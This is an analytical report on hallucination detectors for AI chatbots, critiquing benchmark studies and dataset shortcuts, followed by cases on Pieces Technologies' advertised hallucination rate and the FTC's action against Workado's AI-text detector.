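### The case for a weak audit

The best defence of the law is that it makes employers publish numbers they would otherwise have kept private. Without those disclosures, Gerchick and colleagues could not have found the random scores, impossible ratios and shared results, and the Comptroller's staff could not have checked DCWP's work. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 borrows from New York's. As Washington Legal Foundation describes it, the Connecticut law requires employers to notify people about their tools but doesn't require bias audits, so researchers won't get selection rates to compare.

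This is a fair argument for publishing audits, but it is weaker as a defence of the audits as they stand. Employers who expect a bad result have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't cover their tool, so the published ratios may be better than those of hiring tools in general. Pooling employers' data also makes it hard to connect a ratio with any one employer's decisions. And when an employer replaces last year's audit at the same web address, the public can no longer compare the two to see whether the tool has become more or less fair.

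Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send each audit to DCWP, the enforcing agency, which would keep them all in a public archive. Each audit would use a standard format and include the tool's version, the dates of the data and the range of ratios possible given the missing information. Most of this would take little effort, since auditors already have the figures or can calculate them in minutes. Getting audits from employers that have published nothing would be harder, because DCWP would have to find out which of them use these tools, and it has declined to set up a process for doing so.

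## Hallucination detectors: a controlled test of 22 methods

A company whose AI gives thousands of answers a day needs a detector to count hallucinations. Most detectors rely on one of three kinds of evidence: the source text, other answers to the same question, or the monitored model's internal calculations. A judge model can also classify an answer directly, with or without the source text.

### Checking each claim against the source

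An *entailment model* is a language model, usually small, that estimates whether one piece of text supports another. It returns one probability for support, one for contradiction and one for neither, and the three add up to 1.

Suppose the insurer's chatbot replies, "Your policy pays up to $10,000 for water damage, and you have 60 days to claim." The detector splits this into two claims and pairs each with the retrieved passage, which gives a limit of $5,000 and no deadline. The entailment model might return a 95% probability of contradiction for the first claim and a 90% probability of neither entailment nor contradiction for the second. The detector then combines the results into one score for the reply, often by using the worst claim's score, because averaging would hide one false claim among nine sound ones.

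The developer has to decide what to do about claims that the passage neither supports nor contradicts. A detector that flags only contradictions would miss the invented deadline. One that flags every unsupported claim would catch it, but might also flag harmless advice to dry the carpet quickly.

Splitting the reply can cause errors too. If the chatbot adds "It also covers burst pipes", the software has to replace "it" with "your policy" before checking the claim. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, warns that scores aren't directly comparable between detectors that split replies differently, even if they check the claims in a similar way.

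Small entailment models can also process only short texts. The one used in *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 16 detectors, takes at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, and ignores the rest. To check an answer against a 40-page policy, the software must first find the right paragraph. Larger language models can check answers against longer sources. *RAGTruth* (2024) reports that a fairly small language model trained on answers labelled by people could compete with GPT-4 at this task.

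### Asking the same question several times

When a chatbot answers from memory, a detector has no source passage to check the answer against. Sampling methods instead ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and measure how much the answers disagree. The idea is that a model will usually repeat a fact it has learned well, while its guesses will vary.

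SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, compares the original reply with each of the new ones. In one version, an entailment model estimates the probability that each new reply contradicts each sentence of the original. The software averages each sentence's probabilities over the new replies, and Li and colleagues use the highest of these averages as the score for the whole reply.

*Semantic entropy* groups the sampled answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, so "1932" and "It opened in 1932" would count as one answer. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

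semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over all groups. Suppose someone asks what year a bridge opened, the correct answer is 1932, and the software samples ten answers:

| Sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Six say 1932, three say 1934, one says 1941 | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
| All ten give different years | −10 × 0.1 ln 0.1 | 2.30 |
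| All ten say 1934 | −1 ln 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the model is wrong every time and the detector flags nothing. This can happen when a model has learned a popular mistake. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports a case from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. A method that measured variation between ten samples had an AUROC of 0.27, so it usually rated false answers as safer than true ones. The paper attributes this to myths that the model repeated with confidence.

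Semantic entropy also depends more on the question than on the reply. In the first row, it is 0.90 whether the user saw the right year or a wrong one. It can be high even when every answer is true, for example if someone asks for one side effect of a drug and ten answers each name a different one.

### Reading the model's activations

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token of text. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 80 layers, each list has 8,192 numbers. Researchers hope to find signs in these activations that an answer is false, even when it sounds confident.

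To build such a detector, a developer collects answers that people or another program have labelled as true or false. The developer runs each answer through the model, saves the activations from one or more layers, and trains a classifier on them. The simplest kind gives each number a weight and calculates

probability of hallucination = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. In use, the classifier can score an answer as soon as the model has written it, with no source text and no extra samples.

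SAPLMA, another method from 2023, reads the activations of one layer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's method, DRIFT, reads four of the upper layers, averages each over the tokens of the answer, and records how the activations change between every pair of these layers. This gives 49,164 numbers per answer for Llama-3.3-70B. On TruthfulQA, both methods came close to their best results with about 250 labelled answers, which a small team could produce in a few days. But a classifier with so many weights and so few examples can easily learn quirks of its training set, so its score on that dataset may be a poor guide to how well it works on other text.

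### Datasets that contain the answer

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detectors on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 detectors only on Llama-3.3-70B. On the other 11 models, they ran DRIFT, a variant of DRIFT, SAPLMA and SelfCheckGPT, using two datasets.

The main finding concerns the six datasets, four of which put both a correct answer and a hallucinated one in the prompt. The researchers compared the wording of the false answers with that of the reference answers, using a standard text-similarity measure that uses no information from the model. This measure reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a general question-answering dataset, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. A detector that scores 0.98 on HaluEval may therefore have learned only how the false answers are worded.

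The way HaluEval was built makes this plausible. According to *HaluEval* (2023), ChatGPT was instructed to write the false answers, and a filter then selected the difficult ones. False answers that a model writes on request may share patterns of length or phrasing that its ordinary mistakes don't have.

The similarity score needs the reference answer, so nobody could use it to monitor a chatbot. It shows that a shortcut existed, but not that every detector used it. Five established methods scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on HaluEval despite the shortcut. Better evidence comes from a second test of DRIFT, whose AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions.

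Other datasets have different shortcuts. *HalluMix* (2025) produces some of its hallucinated examples by pairing a summary with an unrelated document. A detector could catch all of these by checking for mismatched topics, such as a summary about football paired with an article about banking, and still miss a reply that gives $10,000 where the policy gives $5,000.

### Results on freely generated answers

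Hussain and Kantarcioglu gave more weight to HaluBench and RAGTruth, the two datasets that they describe as containing freely written answers. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | What it uses | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRIFT | Activations and labels | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | Activations and labels | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| PRISM | Activations and labels | 0.80 | 0.39 |
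| Activation variance | Activations over ten samples, and labels | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| INSIDE | Activations over several samples | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text of ten samples | 0.54 | 0.54 |

DRIFT and SAPLMA also did well on HaluBench with the other models, averaging 0.88 across all 12 models. The researchers write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, no better than guessing. But in their results table, PRISM scored 0.39 and activation variance 0.78. The other 19 methods with a RAGTruth result scored between 0.46 and 0.57.

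Activation variance's score of 0.78 is unlikely to be luck. The researchers used 500 RAGTruth answers and say they kept a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would leave 100 test answers. With that many, a useless detector would usually score between about 0.38 and 0.62. PRISM's result falls within that range, but 0.78 is far above it. Either activation variance worked reasonably well on the hardest dataset or the number is a mistake, and the paper doesn't discuss which.

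In another sign of carelessness, the paper gives DRIFT's AUROC on the medical dataset as 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a table meant to verify the high scores. This discrepancy is a reason not to rely on small differences between methods, but it doesn't invalidate the finding about HaluEval.

The test may also have been unfair to the sampling methods. The paper describes ten random samples per question, but according to its technical notes, all text was generated at a temperature of zero, a setting at which the model always picks the most likely next word. The ten answers would then be nearly identical, leaving almost no disagreement for these methods to measure. INSIDE scored exactly 0.50 on four of the six datasets, as one would expect if the answers were nearly identical. But activation variance also depends on differences between samples, so its score of 0.78 suggests that the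 samples did vary. The 22 methods included two classifiers designed to estimate semantic entropy from activations, but not semantic entropy itself.

### The RAGTruth answers came from other models

A more basic problem with the RAGTruth result is that the classifiers seem almost certain to have examined Llama-3.3-70B's activations while it processed other models' answers, not while it generated its own. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models that generated the answers as three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of which is among the 12 models that Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested. People labelled those particular answers, so the labels would not apply to new answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

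This seriously limits a method meant to detect uncertainty in the model that made the mistake. Llama's activations contain no record of any uncertainty GPT-4 had when it misquoted a document in 2023. They might still show whether the answer conflicts with the document, since Llama processed both. The low scores are evidence that these classifiers can't easily detect such a conflict, but they are not good evidence about classifiers that read a model's activations while it writes.

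Li and colleagues tested that situation by having four Llama and Qwen models write their own answers to prompts from 17 datasets, including RAGTruth. SAPLMA's AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the model. MIND, another activation method, scored between 0.63 and 0.84, compared with 0.51 in the 22-method test.

The handicap probably explains part of this gap, but the two studies also used different versions of detectors with the same names. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained MIND without correct labels, as its inventors intended, while Li and colleagues trained it on labelled answers. Their version of SAPLMA was also a more complex classifier than the one in the 22-method test.

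The labels also differ, because nobody had labelled the new answers and Li and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do it by comparing them with reference answers. A classifier trained and tested on these labels may partly be learning to imitate GPT-4o-mini. The researchers fairly call the labels scalable rather than human-certified, but a score of 0.84 therefore measures agreement with a small, older model.

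They also used the test answers to choose the direction of each score. If a detector scored true answers higher than false ones, they reversed its scores, so no AUROC in their results is below 0.5. This makes weak detectors look better than they are on small datasets. With the 33 test answers in one of their programming datasets, a detector that guessed at random would have an average AUROC of nearly 0.6.

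A fairer test would use a model's own answers with human labels. Some data for this exists, since *LUMINA* also used an extension of RAGTruth with labelled answers from Llama-3-8B. A researcher could run the classifiers on that model and compare the results for its own answers with the results for answers it didn't write.

Belikova and Rykov give a general reason not to compare the two RAGTruth results directly. They argue that a score depends on the benchmark as well as the detector, including who wrote the answers, what counts as an error and how the researchers measured agreement. In one example, they score the same prediction against labels for characters, words, named entities and whole sentences, using the usual measure for each, and the score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00.

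People also disagree about exactly where a hallucination starts and ends. When Belikova and Rykov compared one annotator's markings with the majority of the others', the F1 score for exact matches, which combines precision and sensitivity, was only 0.29 out of 1. They propose a measure that gives a detector credit for marking any text inside the passage that people marked. But their own check shows that a detector could get a perfect score by marking a single letter in each passage. They recommend the measure only as a complement to others.

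### How HaluBench got its labels

The good results on HaluBench need the same scrutiny. Patronus AI published HaluBench to evaluate Lynx, its own hallucination detector, and reports that Lynx beats GPT-4o on it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that an automatic judge model from Patronus labelled the answers. If so, an AUROC of 0.91 shows that a classifier can predict that model's verdicts, which doesn't prove that it can find false statements.

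They also treat HaluBench as free of the shortcut they found elsewhere. But Patronus AI's *Hallucination Detection (Lynx)* lists HaluEval as one of the six parts of HaluBench, along with RAGTruth and sets of financial, medical and reading questions. In the results table, the text-similarity score reached 0.77 on HaluBench, but a diagram in the same paper shows about 0.50.

One more result suggests that the shortcut survived. A DRIFT classifier trained only on HaluEval had an AUROC of 0.73 on HaluBench, which includes HaluEval material. That overlap may explain part of the score but not all of it, because HaluBench also includes RAGTruth material, and a classifier trained on RAGTruth scored 0.31 there. DRIFT also beat the text-similarity score on HaluBench by 0.14, so it probably detected something besides wording. At most, activation classifiers look promising when their training answers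 closely resemble the answers they will check.

### Source-checking detectors were not in the test

None of the 22 methods compares an answer with its source text. SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model, but only to check the reply against other replies. This is a large omission for buyers, because many commercial hallucination checks compare the reply with the retrieved passage. It also matters for RAGTruth, where an answer counts as hallucinated when it departs from its source. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe that dataset as unsolved for activation-based detection, which is a narrower claim than saying it is unsolved for all detectors.

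Source-checking seems to do much better, based on Patronus's figures. On the RAGTruth part of HaluBench, GPT-4 Turbo was 85.0% accurate and GPT-4o 84.3%. Over all six parts, GPT-4o was 86.5% accurate, and Patronus reports a higher figure for Lynx. These are vendor figures from 2024, and today's models would probably do better, but they are still the best published comparison directly relevant to the 22-method test.

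An accuracy of 85% can't be compared directly with an AUROC of 0.47. Accuracy also depends on the mix of labels in the sample. In the 500 RAGTruth answers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu used, a program that always gave the more common label would be right 69% of the time. If Patronus's sample has a similar mix, GPT-4 Turbo made about half as many mistakes as that program would. About one in seven of its verdicts was still wrong.

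It is also unclear how well results on RAGTruth apply to current chatbots, because newer models may make fewer obvious mistakes than Llama 2 did, and the remaining ones may be harder to detect. Researchers still use the dataset. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) tests a source-checking method on RAGTruth and on DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals.

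### Real conversations with chatbots

Most of these datasets use questions that researchers chose. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) instead uses 400 conversations from a collection of real chats recorded between April and August 2023. Each conversation had two questions and two answers, and 25 models wrote the answers. People labelled 251 of the 800 answers (31.4%) as hallucinated.

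Ren and colleagues then asked six open language models to find the hallucinations without any source text. The best, Qwen-3-32B, caught 65% of them, and 63% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 0.64. Gemma-3-27B caught 72%, but only 54% of its flags were correct. Letting several models vote didn't beat the best single model, probably because they tended to make the same mistakes. Showing the models the earlier part of the conversation raised Qwen's F1 score slightly and lowered every other model's.

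Qwen wrongly flagged about 17% of the sound answers, so at the 2% base rate used in the earlier example, its precision would be only about 7%.

The human labels limit how well any detector could score on this test. Three people independently labelled the first 200 conversations, and one person labelled the other 200. The three annotators' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.59. When Ren and colleagues scored them against one another as if they were detectors, the average F1 was 0.74, which makes Qwen's 0.64 look less bad.

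Part of the disagreement probably comes from a broad definition of hallucination. A third of the cases were answers that conflicted with the user's request. In one example, a user asked how to make amphetamine and the model described the drug's effects. The annotators called this a hallucination because the reply didn't answer the question, though a company might regard it as a polite refusal.

The 31.4% is not a hallucination rate for today's chatbots, because the models are from 2023, the researchers left out stories and code, and they picked conversations typical of each topic. A rate that a vendor quotes for a clinical product is also open to question, because it depends on what counts as an error. The study is useful because ordinary users wrote the questions and none of the errors were invented for the test.

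### Methods and costs for customers without model access

A company that uses a closed model through an API can't see the model's activations, so it can't use SAPLMA or DRIFT. It could instead have an open model read the closed model's answers and train a classifier on the open model's activations. The 22-method test did something close to this with RAGTruth, and the scores of 0.46 and 0.47 suggest it works poorly.

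The company can still use any method that needs only text, such as checking replies against a source, comparing several samples, or asking the model how confident it is. If the API also returns the probability of each token, the company can calculate *perplexity*, which is higher when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens it wrote.

Li and colleagues measured the cost of these methods on a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, running on one graphics processor (GPU). The table shows the average time per answer over four tasks and, separately, the range of AUROCs on RAGTruth for their four main models:

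| Method | What the customer needs | Extra replies | Time per answer | AUROC on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0 | 0.05 s | 0.62–0.74 |
| Stated confidence | Text | 1, very short | 0.11 s | 0.60–0.68 |
| Model grades its own answer | Text, preferably with probabilities | 1 | 1.7 s | 0.54–0.73 |
| SelfCheckGPT with entailment | Text | 5 | 4.4 s | 0.61–0.71 |
| Semantic entropy | Text, preferably with probabilities | 5 | 4.4 s | 0.51–0.61 |
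| SAPLMA | Activations and labelled answers | 0 | 0.05 s | 0.70–0.78 |

The slower methods were not clearly better. SelfCheckGPT took about 40 times as long as asking for a confidence score, and its AUROC on RAGTruth was at most 0.10 higher. Semantic entropy did worst, probably because it suits short answers. Five long summaries rarely mean exactly the same thing, so each one tends to form its own group whether or not it contains a mistake.

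The ranking changes with the task. SAPLMA scored 0.86 to 0.93 when models had to choose and call software tools, but only 0.57 to 0.67 on news summaries. On mathematics problems, SelfCheckGPT with entailment scored 0.81 for one model and 0.61 for another. A vendor's average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide to how well its detector will work on one company's chatbot.

If a GPU costs $3 an hour, sampling, which takes 4.4 seconds per answer, costs about 0.4 cents per answer, and asking the model for its confidence costs about 0.01 cents. For 100,000 answers a day, that is roughly $370 compared with $9. Larger models cost far more. Hussain and Kantarcioglu estimate that SelfCheckGPT, with ten extra replies from a 70-billion-parameter model, takes about ten minutes of GPU time per question, which would cost 50 cents at the same hourly price. API customers pay by the token, so they would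 pay for eleven replies instead of one, and the software may have to resend the source passage with each request.

Neither study timed a check against a source, but Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. Once SelfCheckGPT had its five extra replies, comparing them with the original took about 50 milliseconds. Comparing a short reply with one short passage would take about a fifth as long, or 10 milliseconds. Using a large language model for the check would take longer, though it would need only one extra call. The insurer could therefore check every reply against its policy documents and reserve sampling for questions on which the search found no relevant passage.

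## A claimed hallucination rate: Pieces Technologies and the Texas attorney general

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, and its system for finding such errors relied on an AI checker. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company and alleged that the figure was probably wrong.

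### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000

In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written more than a million summaries for 72,000 hospital patients in seven months, with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%. The announcement also gives this rate as a fraction, "<.001". By September 2024 the company had advertised a severe rate below 1 per 100,000 and a "critical" rate below 0.001%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. These two limits are equal, and are 100 times lower than the 2023 limit. A buyer who saw ".001" in one place and ".001%" in another could easily miss the difference.

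The software had written 5.4 million summaries by then. At the limit announced in 2023, up to 5,400 of them could contain a severe hallucination, compared with 54 at the later limit.

A hundredfold improvement is possible, and Pieces' chief executive, Ruben Amarasingham, said in 2023 that the error rate was falling rapidly. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that, to measure the rate, the company's system picks summaries at random and an "adversarial" AI, which looks for faults in the first AI's work, compares them with the medical record. If it suspects a severe hallucination, a physician reviews the summary and corrects any error. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the spokesperson's account doesn't include the number of summaries checked or the share of severe hallucinations that the AI misses, both of which affect the rate.

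The rate also depends on what counts as severe. If a patient takes paracetamol when needed for headaches and the AI's note says 500 mg twice daily, one reviewer might call that a dangerous invention and another a minor slip. Pieces used its own severity scale and said the industry had no standard one, which no one has shown to be wrong. A vendor with its own scale can lower its rate of severe hallucinations by narrowing the definition, even if its summaries stay the same.

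The 2023 announcement also quoted a hospital executive citing the low percentage of edits clinicians made to the summaries. A low edit rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because a busy doctor may miss a wrong sentence or leave it alone. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an AI assistant at a European hospital that received less feedback in routine use than during the pilot. A hospital therefore can't take an absence of complaints as proof that a tool makes no errors.

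Unlike most vendors, Pieces guaranteed its low rate in customers' contracts. But to enforce the guarantee, a hospital would have to count severe hallucinations itself or accept the vendor's count.

### What Texas alleged and what Pieces agreed to

The state relied on its general consumer protection law, which bans false, misleading or deceptive business practices. In a press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) said investigators had found deceptive claims, but then more cautiously called the metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they "may have deceived" hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the software.

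The state didn't give its own error rate in the announcement. Pieces said the investigation had included an interview and extensive documents about its calculations, but the attorney general's office didn't answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the state thought the true rate was 2 or 2,000 per 100,000, or only that Pieces lacked evidence for its claim.

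Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*), it objected that Paxton had accused it of putting the public at risk, although the agreement covered only how it reported hallucinations and didn't mention the safety of its products. The objection is partly fair, since a misleading rate doesn't prove that a summary harmed anyone. But hospitals use such rates to decide how carefully to check the summaries, so the way Pieces reports hallucinations can affect safety.

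The settlement was an *assurance of voluntary compliance*, a set of promises that the state filed in court for approval. Pieces paid no money. The obligations run through 2029, according to *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024).

If Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the result. Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) quotes this clause and notes that Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) adds that Pieces may not make unsubstantiated claims about its accuracy, testing or monitoring. Pieces must also give customers documentation of known risks and limitations, including what they need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy".

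These terms help a hospital check a claim, because a description of the method should show whether physicians read a random sample or only the summaries that an AI had flagged. However, the settlement sets no maximum error rate, and it requires Pieces to explain a metric only if the company uses one in its marketing. Pieces could comply by advertising no rate, which would leave buyers with less information than before.

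### How many summaries someone would have to read

Suppose physicians review *n* randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the company needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

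Supporting a claimed rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean summaries. A company whose true rate was 1 in 10,000, ten times the advertised limit, would still have a 37% chance of getting a clean sample of 10,000.

Any error that the physicians find makes the required sample larger:

| Severe hallucinations found | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 1,000" | Summaries needed to support "under 1 in 100,000" |
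|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 630,000 |

A company should probably plan to check more summaries than the minimum. Even if its true error rate were 1 in 200,000, which is below the advertised limit, it would have only a 22% chance of finding no errors in 300,000 summaries.

The calculation also treats each summary as an independent trial. Pieces had written about 14 summaries per patient by August 2023, and the software might repeat a mistake, such as a wrong allergy, from one summary to the next. If so, 14 summaries of one patient would be weaker evidence about future patients than single summaries of 14 different patients.

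A trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary in *Faithfulness Hallucination Detection in Healthcare AI* (2024), a study by the AI company Mendel and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Clinical Trials Arena reports. At that speed, reviewing 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or a year's work for about 230 full-time clinicians. It would cost $69 million at an assumed $150 an hour, compared with the $25 million Pieces had just raised from investors.

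The 92-minute figure may be too high for this purpose, because the clinicians were labelling every kind of hallucination, and a reviewer looking only for severe ones could work faster. But even at ten minutes per summary, the review would take 50,000 hours. Pieces was producing roughly 340,000 summaries a month between the two announcements, so physicians would have to read most of a month's output. If the company then changed the model, the result might no longer apply.

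The 2023 claim was much easier to support. Reviewing a clean sample of 3,000 summaries would have taken about 4,600 hours at the slower speed, which is expensive but possible for a company with hospital customers.

### What the AI checker would have to prove

An AI checker can read 300,000 summaries overnight if the company rents enough computers. The trouble is that physicians then see only the errors that the checker flags, so the rate they measure leaves out everything it misses. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, so that a million summaries contain 100 severe hallucinations, and the physicians judge every flagged summary correctly:

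| Share of severe hallucinations the checker flags | Hallucinations physicians confirm | Apparent rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 9 |
| 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 5% | 5 | 0.5 |

With the worst checker, the company could honestly report a rate below 1 per 100,000 when the true rate was 10. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the checker would go on missing 95% of the errors. The correction is simple if the checker's sensitivity is known:

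true rate = confirmed hallucinations ÷ (summaries checked × sensitivity).

A checker of known quality would greatly reduce the time physicians spend reading. At 80% sensitivity, the company would need a clean result on 375,000 summaries instead of 300,000. If the checker wrongly flagged 1% of them, physicians would have 3,750 to read, which would take 5,750 hours at 92 minutes each, about an eightieth of the time needed without the checker.

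But measuring sensitivity again means reading summaries that the checker didn't flag. If severe hallucinations occur once in 100,000 summaries, people would have to read about 10 million summaries, nearly twice as many as Pieces had ever produced, to collect 100 of them. If physicians read 3,000 unflagged summaries and find no severe hallucinations, they have shown only that the rate among unflagged summaries is below 1 in 1,000.

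The practical alternative is to plant errors in real summaries or use errors from an older, less accurate model. This can give a decent estimate, but the planted errors may be easier to spot than the current model's own, as with the invented answers in HaluEval. If the checker and the model that writes the summaries were trained similarly, they may also make the same mistakes in interpreting a record.

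Published results suggest that a good checker catches most but not nearly all hallucinations. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker for medical summaries that flagged 73 of the 83 sentences (88%) that clinicians had marked as hallucinated. The share ranged from 81% to 100%, depending on the dataset and the clinician. The checker's thresholds came from labelled examples, and mistakes in those labels did the most damage when they coincided with the judge model's mistakes. Not all 83 sentences were severe errors, so the checker could catch a higher or lower share of severe errors.

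Physicians aren't perfect judges either. Mendel's checker, Hypercube, flagged too many hallucinations but also found some that the human experts had missed. The researchers proposed running it before expert review, much like the arrangement at Pieces. Mendel sells Hypercube and so has an interest in the proposal, but the combined process makes sense for correcting summaries. Its sensitivity needs to be measured only if someone wants to calculate a hallucination rate from the corrections.

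A more recent example shows how a vendor can skip that measurement. Tortus sells software that writes notes of medical consultations. Khalil's *Hardening The Shell* describes a Tortus system that finds unsupported statements in the notes and deletes or edits them. Tortus ran it in the background from September to December 2025, without changing the notes doctors received. The share of notes with no hallucinations rose from about 34% to over 86%.

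Tortus used the same checks to find errors and to approve corrections, so a hallucination that the checks couldn't detect counted as absent both before and after correction. Khalil acknowledges that the system doesn't yet reliably detect some subtler errors, such as contradictions within a note. He also says the system found unsupported claims in over 130,000 consultations, but a chart starts with only 81,253 hallucinations, perhaps because it covers only some of the consultations. The system may well improve the notes, but 86% is the share that passed Tortus's own checks, and the share without hallucinations is probably lower.

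### Rates that clinicians measured

Tortus had earlier published a study with human labels, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). In 18 experiments with different prompts and ways of dividing up the task, GPT-4 wrote 450 notes, containing 12,999 sentences, from 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

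| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the doctors counted | Note sentences without support in the transcript | Relevant transcript sentences missing from the note |
| Errors | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A vendor that advertises only a hallucination rate doesn't report omissions. It could lower that rate by shortening its summaries, at the risk of omitting something a doctor needs.

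The choice of unit also makes a large difference. A rate of 1.47% of sentences works out at 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note, so as many as 42% of the notes could have contained one. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. The two results may therefore describe similar quality, even though 42% is almost 30 times 1.47%.

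The unit also matters when reading newer results. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) covers a tool built into hospital records. If the headline means 12% of sentences, the tool's hallucination rate is about eight times GPT-4's in Asgari and colleagues' study, but if it means 12% of summaries, the rate is much lower than GPT-4's in Kornblith's study.

The 1.47% is also an average over experiments of very different quality. One method, which first extracted a list of facts from the transcript, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes. One of the best prompts produced only one major hallucination in 25 notes, but also ten major omissions. One major hallucination in so few notes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5. Choosing the best of many prompts on such small samples also makes the chosen prompt look better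 than it is.

Asgari and colleagues argue that their best versions made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found one error and four omissions per human-written note. That comparison is weak because the two studies counted errors separately, possibly by different standards. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: LLM-Produced Discharge Summaries Comparable to MD-Produced Ones* describes a more direct comparison, covering 100 hospital stays. The AI's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors. Some of the physicians' errors may have been true facts that they knew but nobody had written down.

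None of these studies tested Pieces, and GPT-4 is an old model. Still, their results make a rate of 1 per 100,000 look surprising. Kornblith reports that harm was usually unlikely, but three errors scored at least 4 out of 7, the level for potential permanent harm. Even if those three errors were spread over 200 summaries, one per visit from each of the two models tested, the rate would be 1,500 per 100,000. Pieces could have had a far lower rate by using a stricter definition of severity and correcting errors before doctors saw them, but it would have needed strong evidence to show this.

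Hospital summaries may also be harder to write than notes of a single consultation, because the record changes during a patient's stay. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 12 of 19 hallucinations were errors of context, typically old test values or levels of assistance presented as current. A checker that only looks for a matching statement in the record would miss these errors, because the statements were once true.

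### Workado's 98% accurate detector

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a similar case in April 2025 against Workado, which sold a program for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the program as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to the FTC's complaint.

Workado claimed to have developed the detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text. A detector can do well on student essays and still fail on blogs, so Workado's problem was different from Pieces's. Testing the detector on 100 ordinary web pages would have been enough to show that the 98% figure was wrong, but customers would have learned little about its accuracy on web pages from a test on even a million academic papers.

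Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The FTC says the order bars Workado from advertising the effectiveness of its AI detection products unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes the claim. Workado must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and send the FTC compliance reports for four years. The listed terms include no payment, but a company that breaks a final order can face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation.

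The FTC's complaint alleged that the 98% claim was false, misleading or unsubstantiated. "Unsubstantiated" matters most for vendors of monitoring software, because a company can break the law just by making a claim it lacks the evidence for. The Texas settlement likewise bars Pieces from making unsubstantiated claims, so the company couldn't defend a future claimed rate of 1 per 100,000 by pointing out that nobody had disproved it.

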